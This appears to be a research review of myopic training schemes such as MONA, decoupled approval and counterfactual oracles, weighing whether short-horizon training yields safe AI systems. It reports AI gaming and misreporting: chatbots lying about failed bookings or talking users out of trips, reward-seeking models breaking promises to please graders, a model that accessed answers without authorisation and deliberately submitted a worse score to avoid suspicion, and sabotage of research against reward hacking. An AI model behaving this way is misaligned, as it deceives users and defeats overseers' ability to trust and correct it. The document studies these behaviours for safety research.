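Scoring smaller pieces of an answer would turn some single-step persuasion into the multi-step kind, which MONA does not reward. Suppose an answer opens with a useless compliment that raises the score of the weak advice after it. If the evaluator scores the whole answer, the compliment increases the reward. If the evaluator scores the opening before reading on, and training gives the opening no credit for the later score, a useful first sentence earns more reward than the compliment. This fails when the compliment pleases the evaluator enough to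 earn a high score by itself.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that keeping steps short enough to be safe may severely constrain very capable systems. They have not tested this approach on persuasive text. Each piece of an answer also needs its own score. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, two oracles each supply half of a ten-bit answer. Each half may be too short to do harm, but the oracles could cooperate on a harmful whole if people cannot score the first half before asking for the second.

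Waiting before scoring would let some influences fade. A user might see through flattery the next morning, though a false belief that nothing contradicts could last for years. In the RLHS study, buyers gave their second rating after learning how the purchase had turned out, and this news exposed the misleading answers, so the study does not test waiting alone. The user and the adviser also must not talk during the delay. If they do, the first answer can affect its own score by steering the rest of the conversation, which restores the multi-step incentive that MONA removes.

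A third option is to take the scoring away from the person the text addresses. Williams and colleagues tried this with a second language model that read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version they tried worked best in every setting. In one setting, a chatbot's attempt to book a ticket fails and the user cannot see the error. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. When the filter was used, it instead learned to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The second model detected the lie but often missed the attempts to dissuade the user, which can look like ordinary advice.

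An evaluator that reads no prose cannot be persuaded by it, but a model can still exploit what the evaluator checks. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the training reward came from running each program on two simple tests, chosen because human judges tended to write only a few simple tests. The trained model wrote incorrect programs that passed such tests. Its programs were also harder to read, and the human judges accepted more of the faulty ones.

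Christiano's counterfactual oversight, in which the evaluator writes an answer before seeing the system's, would work even for the moral questions that a counterfactual oracle has to leave out. But if the user is the evaluator, the system would learn to give the answer the user would have written anyway, which is of little help to someone who asked because they did not know. To be useful, the system would need to learn from answers written by people who know more than the user, or who have assistants and more time to think.

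## Whether short-sighted training produces a short-sighted system

Decoupled approval and MONA both use a myopic training rule, which trains each action only on its own score and gives it no credit for later ones. The resulting system may still plan ahead and choose actions for their effect on later scores, in which case the system itself is not myopic. Language models already show such a gap between training and behaviour. Their initial training rewards predicting one word fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.

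### Ngo's argument

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), Richard Ngo argued that a myopic training rule need not produce a myopic system, and that the rule offers little protection by itself. Suppose an agent sends an email whose value will become clear only when the reply arrives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the evaluator can score the email 0, wait for the reply, and then reward or penalise the agent, and training passes the credit back to the email. Under myopic training, the evaluator has to judge the email immediately, so the agent can learn about long-term effects only if the approval score includes a forecast of the email's consequences.

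Ngo then shows that approval scores can be converted into ordinary rewards. Let M(s, a) be the evaluator's approval of action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. The converted reward is

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is the highest approval available for any action a′ in the next state. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards over a long horizon ranks actions exactly as a myopic agent ranks them by M, because whatever the formula subtracts at one step comes back at the next.

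The adviser's figures show how this works. The user asks two questions, charm affects only the second score, and there is no discounting.

| First answer | Approval | Best approval at the second question | Converted reward | Total after the best second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Charming | 4 | 11 | −7 | 4 |

The plain answer wins by 2 points under either method, because the formula subtracts the 5 points that charm adds to the next score. A short horizon is therefore not the only way to remove the gain from charm. The equivalence also means that a short horizon cannot make bad approval scores safe.

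Ngo argues that approval scores can be bad in the same way as rewards. Suppose an evaluator gives more approval to actions that they expect to yield more berries. Acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would both help an agent collect berries. If the evaluator foresees this and cares only about berries, they will approve of both, and a myopically trained agent will learn both.

Manipulation can also survive short-sighted training. Suppose several actions together lead to a state that the evaluator wrongly considers wonderful. If the evaluator sees the whole sequence before scoring it, they will approve of every step, and training will reinforce the steps much as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA later ruled out scores that depend on outcomes, which prevents this. But Ngo held that cutting the sequence short was not enough, and an evaluator who foresees that state and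 misjudges it may indeed approve of each step in advance.

His remaining premise concerns the system itself. Training favours actions that score well, regardless of how the system chooses them. A system could learn to predict what a far-sighted evaluator will approve of by planning as the evaluator does, and it may then use that ability to pursue goals that its training rule never rewarded.

### Replies to Ngo

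Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that myopic training does not imply myopic thinking, but defended myopic training by arguing that it makes small errors less dangerous. A small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan score highest, whereas a small error in approval is less likely to, because the evaluator would have to approve of the catastrophic steps. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. The game's scoring rewarded this, but a person asked to approve each move would have refused. Likewise, an evaluator who likes berries would object on seeing an agent try to take over the world to get more of them.

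In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Alex Turner made the related point that many more or less independent judgments would have to add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the judgments are not independent. If the evaluator judges every action by whether it will lead to more berries, one mistake in how the evaluator works this out can affect all the scores.

Much of this dispute is about how people form judgments. Shah thinks they often rely on habits and intuitions rather than forecasts. For example, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five others, and he doubts they reach this view by comparing outcomes. But he accepts that an evaluator training an agent more intelligent than themselves would probably have to focus on consequences. His defence is therefore strongest while the evaluator, with any help they have, remains more capable than the agent.

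Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, offered imitation as a counterexample to Ngo's claim. If training rewards a system for matching what a person would have done, nobody judges its actions by their effects, so manipulating the person earns no reward. Christiano's counterfactual oversight works this way. A system trained like this will answer as the person would if it tries to match them on the present question, but if it tries to keep its total error low over many questions, it could give simpler answers now to make its later work easier.

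Farquhar and colleagues, citing Ngo, concede that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee behaviour. If developers succeed in giving a model a "character", they write, it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning did not directly encourage. They argue that training is unlikely to teach an opaque long-term strategy, because an agent gets no extra reward for one under MONA and carrying it out will probably have drawbacks. This is a good reason to expect MONA not to create such strategies, but a weaker reason to expect it to remove a tendency that a model brings from earlier training, especially if the tendency barely lowers the model's scores on the tasks used in MONA.

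### How selection brings back a long horizon

Developers can also restore a long horizon without changing the training rule, by choosing among trained systems according to their total scores. Suppose a company trains several advisers with MONA, lets each serve its own users for ten questions, and releases the one with the highest total. An adviser that gives only plain answers scores 60, while one that happens to open with a charming answer scores 103. The company's choice rewards that opening for raising later scores, which MONA never did.

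Krueger and colleagues studied this effect with population-based training, a method that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth, then makes random changes to the training settings. Each learner may be short-sighted, but which ones get copied depends on their performance at the end of an interval, after the benefits of their earlier actions have had time to appear.

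The researchers built two simple "unit tests" to detect whether a training method makes learners pursue such payoffs. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended predictions are 0 and 0. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current average squared error but removes the other number's entire variance from the next error. This lowers the total error over the two steps if that variance is greater than 0.25. A learner fails the test if it accepts the larger current error to reduce the next one.

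The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting gives the agent a higher reward in the current round, while cooperating increases its reward in the next. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so an agent that learns as intended should always defect. Cooperation, though usually desirable, counts as failure here because it shows the agent giving up current reward to increase later reward.

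Ordinary learning algorithms passed the tests, but adding population-based training could make them fail often, even though the rewards stayed the same. Q-learning also failed sometimes, probably because of the same confounding that affected it in decoupled approval before the correction.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. With population-based training, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. At the same level of performance, the recommender also changed its user base more. The researchers built users' responses to recommendations into the simulation, so it is not evidence of how strongly real users respond. It shows that changing how learners are selected can increase influence even when the scores have not changed.

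Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection, so it cannot benefit from what it did there. In the adviser example, each user would take successive questions to different advisers. The adviser that charmed a user would score 4, and other advisers would receive the higher scores that followed. Context swapping worked in both unit tests but not in the recommender simulation. It also assumes that the copies do not affect one another, but real users talk to each other.

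### Retraining on people the system has changed

Influence can carry over from one version of a system to the next even if nobody selects for it. Suppose charming answers change users' tastes, so that affected users rate such answers 5 points higher. Once earlier advisers have affected more than 40% of users, charming answers score higher on average than plain ones, and myopic training on these users' ratings will teach the next adviser to charm.

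Retraining alone did not reward the earlier advisers for making this possible. But developers would create that incentive if they compared whole lines of models over several rounds and kept the line with the best scores. Bengio and colleagues require that Scientist AI not be selected based on the effects of published answers, which would rule out this kind of comparison.

The group of people who supply the data can also change. Krueger and colleagues describe a news outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. Each retraining on data from the remaining readers can reinforce the change.

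### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

Ngo's claim that systems may acquire goals their training never rewarded can sound speculative, but training certainly spreads some traits that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be recognised from the answer itself, the change in its average level after a training step is

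change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers refer to later questions, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of all others by 0.8. Their share rises from 50% to 60%. The trait can spread even if the reward doesn't depend on it, as long as answers that have it tend to score better for some other reason. A trait that appears in no answers cannot spread in this way.

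Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with another person's suggested answer. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

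Each question involved a single scored answer, so the model could learn to defer without receiving credit for later scores. The result is less surprising because the suggestions helped the model earn reward in training. It concerns deference rather than long-term planning, but training could teach planning in the same way if answers produced by planning ahead also earned higher immediate scores.

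### Evidence that models aim at the grader

Reward-seeking would matter especially for the four designs. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on its conclusion. The boat that went round in circles was reward hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides against cheating on a programming test only because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it does no reward hacking.

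A reward-seeker often behaves well, so Højmark and colleagues looked for cases where it would behave differently from a model that follows its developers' intentions. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

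| Version of o3, without safety training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The difference is more informative than the individual rates because, on the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more closely on matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so they had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained. But the size of the trend varied between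 evaluations, and all these versions came from one training run.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) made a first attempt to repeat the finding on another model, applying the method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. The o3 result is therefore good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but not that it always does.

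Variety in the training tasks may be part of the explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

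Meinke had reached a similar hypothesis with a simpler model, *Physics of RL*. In it, an agent can either reason about what the grader rewards or use a skill specific to the task. Whichever approach it uses more improves faster, and some of the improvement transfers to other tasks. If reasoning about the grader has an advantage on average at the start and transfers at least as well as the specific skills, then adding enough different tasks makes it dominate, even if it was rare at first. Meinke calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including the one that getting better at a task directly does not help the agent when it reasons about the grader.

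This argument also applies to systems trained with a short horizon. A system trained with MONA on many tasks would receive a score at every step, and learning to predict the evaluator could help it on every task. MONA might therefore produce a system that reasons a lot about its evaluator, even though training gives it no incentive to influence that evaluator's later scores.

### A reward-seeker under the four designs

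Such a system's behaviour would depend on which scores it sought. The table below is inferred from how each design collects its scores, assuming the system has already acquired the goal.

| Design | If it seeks only the current score | If it also seeks later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | Proposes whatever would score best if the evaluator reviewed it | Uses actions that nobody reviews to influence later reviews |
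| Decoupled approval | Takes actions that raise the score of whichever query comes next | Also looks for actions that raise scores permanently |
| Counterfactual oracle | Forecasts accurately in case its answer is erased | Uses published answers to make later questions easier to predict |
| MONA | Influences the evaluator only if the same action's score rises | Accepts a lower score now to soften later judgments |

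Decoupled approval shows most clearly why removing a training incentive differs from removing a motive. Suppose charm works at once and raises every score by 5. An adviser that always charms receives 9 for each draft, while one that always gives plain answers receives 6. An adviser that wanted high scores would therefore charm. But if the charming adviser occasionally drafted a plain answer, the charmed user would give it 11 rather than 9, and the training update would make plain answers more common. This correction would not happen if the adviser never drafted a plain answer.

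MONA would also correct an adviser that accepted a lower score now to charm people into giving higher ones later. But the correction may not change the goal behind the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a reward-seeker's bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader rewards in that setting. Some reward-seekers might also want approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and these would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer affect them. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by members of the same team, lists whether reward-seeking models are harder to align as an unanswered question.

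There are arguments on both sides about whether MONA would at least keep a reward-seeker focused on the current step. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that seek the return on a single action and suggests that they may be less likely to try to take over than systems that seek reward over a whole episode. MONA's training scores that single-action return, so seeking it would be a natural goal for a system trained this way to acquire.

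Joe Carlsmith, however, argues in *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, even if the episodes are short. MONA could fit that description, since it combines one-step episodes with far-sighted approval. Meinke also points to a model that had learned to reward hack and aimed to sabotage research against reward hacking, so that future copies of itself could reward hack more easily. He regards this as mild evidence that a model can come to value reward in general, rather than only the reward for its own current task. In a counterfactual oracle, such a goal would increase the danger from correlated copies.

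The main experiments on these designs do not settle whether short-sighted training produces a short-sighted system. Højmark and colleagues studied models that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. The tests of decoupled approval and MONA measured whether agents tampered or hacked, without first giving them a goal of seeking reward. In the closest case, MONA's grid-world agents started with a habit of blocking the camera and unlearned it. But those small networks had no beliefs about a grader that they could carry into a new situation.

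### Tests of what a system has learned

Good behaviour in training doesn't show that a system is myopic, because the system may seek higher later scores but have had no chance to gain by influencing them. In Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, a system can raise its later scores by accepting a lower one now. The task is so simple that a system is unlikely to pass merely because it failed to learn the task. The tests can reveal a flaw in a training method, as they did with population-based training. They are less informative about a large language model that brings goals from earlier training and may behave differently on a task more relevant to those goals.

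In REALab, agents had a more direct opportunity to raise later scores, and DA-PG agents tampered no more often than they would have by accident. But the agents were tested in the environment where they had trained, and training had already taught them which actions to repeat.

Højmark and colleagues' method goes further by changing what a model believes about its grader and then observing its behaviour. To check the method, they applied it to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reward hack. On average, behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the reward-hacking versions, so the method detected the expected difference. However, it measures reward-seeking in general and does not distinguish a model that seeks only the current score from one that would give up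 some of it to influence later scores. It also does not show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and wrote the code the user would prefer. This is why they changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. Results from one kind of task may not carry over to another, since a model might ignore graders in ordinary conversation but think about them constantly while programming.

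Reading a model's written reasoning can help. The late and early o3 versions discussed graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to elicit this, but they took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Without that written reasoning, its answer would have looked like an honest, imperfect attempt.

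Inspecting a model's internal activity could reveal reasoning that it does not write down, and Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that some reasoning about graders can be detected only this way. Soubki and colleagues tracked a model's internal features as it trained on arithmetic word problems, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates the model's activity into simpler patterns. To keep the measurements comparable, they trained only the layers after the one they measured. Their equation closely matched how often the features appeared, so researchers can track the spread of an internal trait during training. But they must first identify the pattern that corresponds to the trait, and a feature found in arithmetic is very different from an intention to influence a future evaluator.

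## What the designs cost in capability

Training with a short horizon discards information about which early steps of a finished task helped. The loss in capability depends on how much of this information the evaluator's approval can replace.

### What good foresight can recover

In theory, approval can make up for all of the lost capability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if each action's approval equals the total reward that the best policy would collect from the next state onward. The immediate reward plus this approval then equals the total reward from taking the action and acting perfectly afterwards, so a system that picks the action with the highest sum at every step follows the best policy.

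An evaluator who could give such approval would already have to know how well the best policy would do, so the theorem shows only what is possible. Another of their theorems assumes only that approval equals the total reward some expert would collect from the next state. Under that assumption, MONA does at least as well as the expert from any starting point, whereas a perfect imitation of the expert would only match them.

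For example, suppose a programmer's own way of repairing a faulty program earns 5 points in total. She would not think to reorganise the file first, but she could earn 8 points from a reorganised file. Reorganising earns nothing immediately, so its score under MONA is 0 + 8, compared with 5 for her own approach, and the system learns to reorganise the file. A system trained with MONA can surpass its evaluator in this way because people often recognise a good position that they would not have reached themselves.

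Both theorems assume exact estimates and perfect training. They also measure success by the reward the developers wrote down, including any mistakes in it. In Camera Dropbox, for example, an exact forecast of the uncorrected reward would have favoured blocking the camera.

A longer horizon usually brings more reward, but Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step counterexample in which an agent starts by choosing between two paths, with total rewards of 91 and −91.

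| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts one step takes the upper path and ends with 91. An agent that counts two steps sees a total of −9 on the upper path and 9 on the lower, so it takes the lower path and ends with −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the upper path again. A longer horizon therefore guarantees the highest total only when it covers the whole task.

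An agent with a one-step horizon may still carry out a multi-step hack by accident, but Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

### Strategies that nobody would approve in advance

The clearest example of what MONA gives up is move 37 by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. An evaluator scoring it before seeing its results would have given it low approval, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

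Ordinary reinforcement learning could safely reward Move 37 because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward may contain mistakes, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or a hack. The evaluator may be unable to tell which, and MONA gives up the discoveries along with the hacks.

In the loan experiment, a developer who saw only the scores would have concluded that MONA produced the worse model. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model from ordinary training scored higher only by using nationality, which the researchers did not want it to do.

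### Six ways to produce approval

The evaluator can recover some of the lost reward by using better predictions or by looking at what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues describe six options, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the evaluator produces approval | What training can reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Only steps that fit a plan the evaluator could carry out |
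| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Steps whose value the evaluator can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | Steps that the predictor expects to score well, even if the evaluator does not understand them |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | Steps that nudge the evaluator into completing a hack |
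| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Almost anything that succeeds in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality and uses the result | The same behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the second option will often be the right one, and they used it in their main language-model experiments. It is less restrictive than the first because people can judge many plans they could not have devised or carried out, but the evaluator still has to see why a step is useful.

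Using a stronger predictor to make the forecast allows more strategies but can reintroduce hacks. In a prediction market, traders bet on an outcome, and the price serves as a forecast. If traders bet on the final reward in the loan task, they might notice that a rewrite hints at nationality and predict a high reward. The evaluator would then approve the rewrite without knowing about the hint.

The same thing can happen with the adviser. Suppose the evaluator's approval for the first answer is a forecast of the second answer's score, assuming the second answer is plain. A charming first answer will raise that score from 6 to 11, so an accurate forecast would be 11. The evaluator could instead forecast what the second answer will be worth by their present standards, which is 6 whether or not the first answer is charming.

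| First answer | Immediate score | Total if approval forecasts the next score | Total if approval forecasts the next answer's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Charming | 4 | 4 + 11 = 15 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

If the forecaster predicts the score, charming the evaluator becomes an advantage again, and a more accurate forecaster would make that advantage more reliable. The protection depends on asking the forecaster to predict the right quantity.

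### Approval from a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on results by having a frozen copy of Gemini make the loan decisions. They compared this with approval from a language model that rated the rewrites directly. To find out whether nationality influenced the decisions, they changed only the nationality on each application.

This change made little difference when ratings were used as approval, but it altered the decisions when the frozen model's results were used instead. Freezing the decision-maker had removed the incentive for a model to coordinate with its own future self, but not the incentive to influence another model.

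Hints of nationality in a rewrite can be hard to spot. In one example from ordinary training, an applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The rewrite presented her low debt-to-income ratio as a strength when the application described her as Welsh, but presented her very low disposable income as a concern when it described her as English. Neither rewrite mentioned her nationality.

Developers have a practical reason to want approval of this kind, because a program can produce it for every step. With MONA, they have to give up this automated feedback and rely on somebody's judgment of each step.

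### Longer horizons and unreliable foresight

Developers can also compromise by counting a few steps of actual reward and using approval for everything after that. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox with value iteration, a method that calculates the best action in every position. They varied the number of reward steps counted from one to the full 50. They also added random errors to the approval, in some tests with a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the 1 point for pushing in a box.

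With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended at a one-step horizon but blocked the camera once the horizon was long enough. When approval was less reliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task well. Even with large errors in the approval, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizons.

Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very unreliable approval. Unreliable approval can therefore be worse for safety than none, because its errors may happen to favour the steps of a hack.

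In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. To use this pattern to choose a horizon, a developer would have to know how long the shortest hack is, which nobody would know in a realistic task. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend a cautious estimate.

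The random errors are also less harmful to training than many errors that people make. If an evaluator consistently overrates confident answers, training can reinforce confidence across many questions. The results support using imperfect approval when its errors are random, but they do not show how much systematic error MONA can tolerate.

### Approval learned from examples

Heath made the approval in Camera Dropbox more realistic by replacing the perfect evaluator with one learned from examples. Two simple classifiers took the time, the state of the grid and the agent's action as input. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

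The best version learned from a dataset of 512 examples and adjusted its probabilities to make them more accurate. The agent trained on its approval never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the agents with perfect approval. Its average return was −0.363, which is consistent with usually running out of time, since an agent that fails to finish within 50 steps scores −0.5.

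Short training is a likely explanation. Heath's best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents. Heath also ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that cannot complete the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. With longer training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour or find a way to exploit the classifiers.

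Training one of the classifiers to predict hacking also required examples that somebody had already identified as hacks, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary. The experiment shows that researchers can connect learned approval to MONA, but it does not measure how much learned approval reduces capability after full training.

### What each design asks for

The other designs also limit what a system can learn, but the main burden differs.

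| Design | Evaluator's work | Training data | Suitable questions or tasks | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agents | Careful review of selected proposals, with help from assistants | At most 1% of the main agent's proposals in Christiano's protocol | Those where the agent can explain its proposals | Good actions that the evaluator would reject |
| Decoupled approval | Scoring actions that the system did not take | About 100 million steps per agent in REALab | Those where reading about an action does not distort its score | Actions whose benefits the evaluator cannot foresee |
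| Counterfactual oracles | Little, once automatic scoring is in place | About 100 questions per training case at a 1% erasure rate | Questions that later events settle | Erased answers and most open-ended advice |
| MONA | A forecast of each step's value | A score for every training step | Tasks with steps that the evaluator can judge | Strategies whose value becomes clear only from results |

Counterfactual oracles need the least human judgment but can answer the fewest kinds of questions. The three approval-based designs suit more tasks, but all are limited by the evaluator's abilities. MONA also requires a forecast for every step, which is a burden on long tasks.

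Developers can reduce this burden by using larger steps or an AI evaluator. But larger steps leave more room for single-step hacks, and an AI evaluator may make errors that training can exploit. Farquhar and colleagues also allow for slow methods during training, including research projects on the likely effects of an action.

### Scoring the steps or the result

Earlier research on mathematics suggests that scoring reasoning steps need not make a system less capable. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on school-level problems and compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on the reasoning.

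The two kinds of feedback led to similar final-answer error rates. Without reward models, the rate was 23.5% with feedback on final answers and 22.3% with training on human-written solutions. With reward models, the rates were 16.6% and 14.8%, respectively.

The quality of the reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct final answers, 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for the best method that used reinforcement learning on step scores. Faulty work can therefore lead to a correct result, much as a manipulative answer can receive a high rating.

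That step-scoring method was also close to MONA. It treated each step as a separate episode, generated 96 possible next steps, and kept the one that a model of human judgments scored highest. Its final-answer error rate was 12.9%, compared with 12.7% for the best method based on whole solutions, so the shorter horizon reduced accuracy only slightly.

This is encouraging evidence for MONA, but the task was unusually favourable. Solutions had at most 15 steps, and people could check each step. The step-scoring model had also started from a model trained on final answers, so it was not completely independent of results. People still had to label 9,856 steps across 1,560 solutions.

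Feedback on results can sometimes teach a model to check steps without labels for those steps. Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. If a model can predict the result only by following the reasoning, rewarding accurate predictions also rewards checking the steps. This fails when the model can guess the result from superficial clues, or when the steps only loosely determine success. Advice often has the second problem, since a good recommendation can turn out badly.

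### How the comparison changes on longer tasks

Two theoretical results appear to disagree about how much step scores help as tasks grow longer. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. They suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

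*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses how many examples it takes to train a verifier, a model that checks solutions. If a fault may lie in any one of n steps, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly

n / ln n

The saving is about 6.7-fold for 20 steps and 21.7-fold for 100 steps. The results are compatible because a saving of this size fits within the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow. A 21.7-fold difference can still determine whether a developer can afford to train a system.

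If a person labels every step, a 100-step example needs 100 judgments instead of one, so even with 21.7 times fewer examples, the total number of judgments is about 4.6 times as high. MONA's main drawback on long tasks may therefore be the evaluator time it requires.

Developers of long-running agents want detailed feedback but usually try to avoid paying people to provide it. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a single reward at the end becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as tasks lengthen. Nearly all the research it reviews on more detailed feedback aims to obtain it without people labelling the steps. Models trained to score steps may also become less accurate when the agent enters situations unlike those in their training data, according to *MileGPO* (2026).

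Many methods instead calculate step scores from results. *AttnSR* (2026) uses a language model's attention, a measure of which earlier text influences its output, to find the steps most relevant to its final response. The final step then determines whether training rewards or penalises those steps. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, the method improved performance throughout training and reduced the agent's interactions with the environment by 29.9%.

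In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also obtained consistent improvements on ScienceWorld and two other agent benchmarks. Their method gives less weight to a step's estimated contribution when later events account for most of the variation in results. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes several other methods that build step scores from completed attempts and notes that they mainly redistribute rewards across an attempt.

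These methods make training more efficient, but they use the information that MONA excludes. If a charming opening led to a high final rating, a method that traced the rating back more accurately could reinforce the charm more strongly. The success of these methods shows that detailed feedback helps on long tasks, but we can infer little from it about how well an agent would perform if that feedback came only from foresight.

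*ProCredit* (2026) comes closer to MONA. It runs a task's acceptance checks while the agent is still working and credits any progress to the turn in which it occurs. Adding the same information only to the score for the whole attempt did not help. A check that passes immediately after an edit could serve as MONA's immediate reward. But *ProCredit* also credits the whole attempt, so its results do not show that a one-step horizon would be enough.

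### The advice to wait

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for current systems. They considered the systems too weak, and their uses too low in stakes, to justify the loss of performance. They recommended more monitoring first and expected MONA to become useful once agents could hide their hacks from monitors.

They recommended that, for now, developers who use a monitor's score as a reward avoid full-horizon reinforcement learning unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. The run with the reversed monitor suggests that hidden reasoning can also arise without such a penalty.

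Agents have since become much more capable at long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work for long periods. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access when it saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed. It restored limited access after adding evaluations, further alignment training, monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and more control for users.

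In September 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* reported that OpenAI had disclosed at least six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The next month, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

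These events weaken the case for waiting, because some current agents are capable and do more than low-stakes work, and monitoring can miss serious incidents or find them late. But the disclosures do not establish that credit from later rewards caused the behaviour, so they cannot show that MONA would have prevented it. An evaluator who approved each step might have refused an attempt to get around a restriction, or mistaken it for ordinary troubleshooting.

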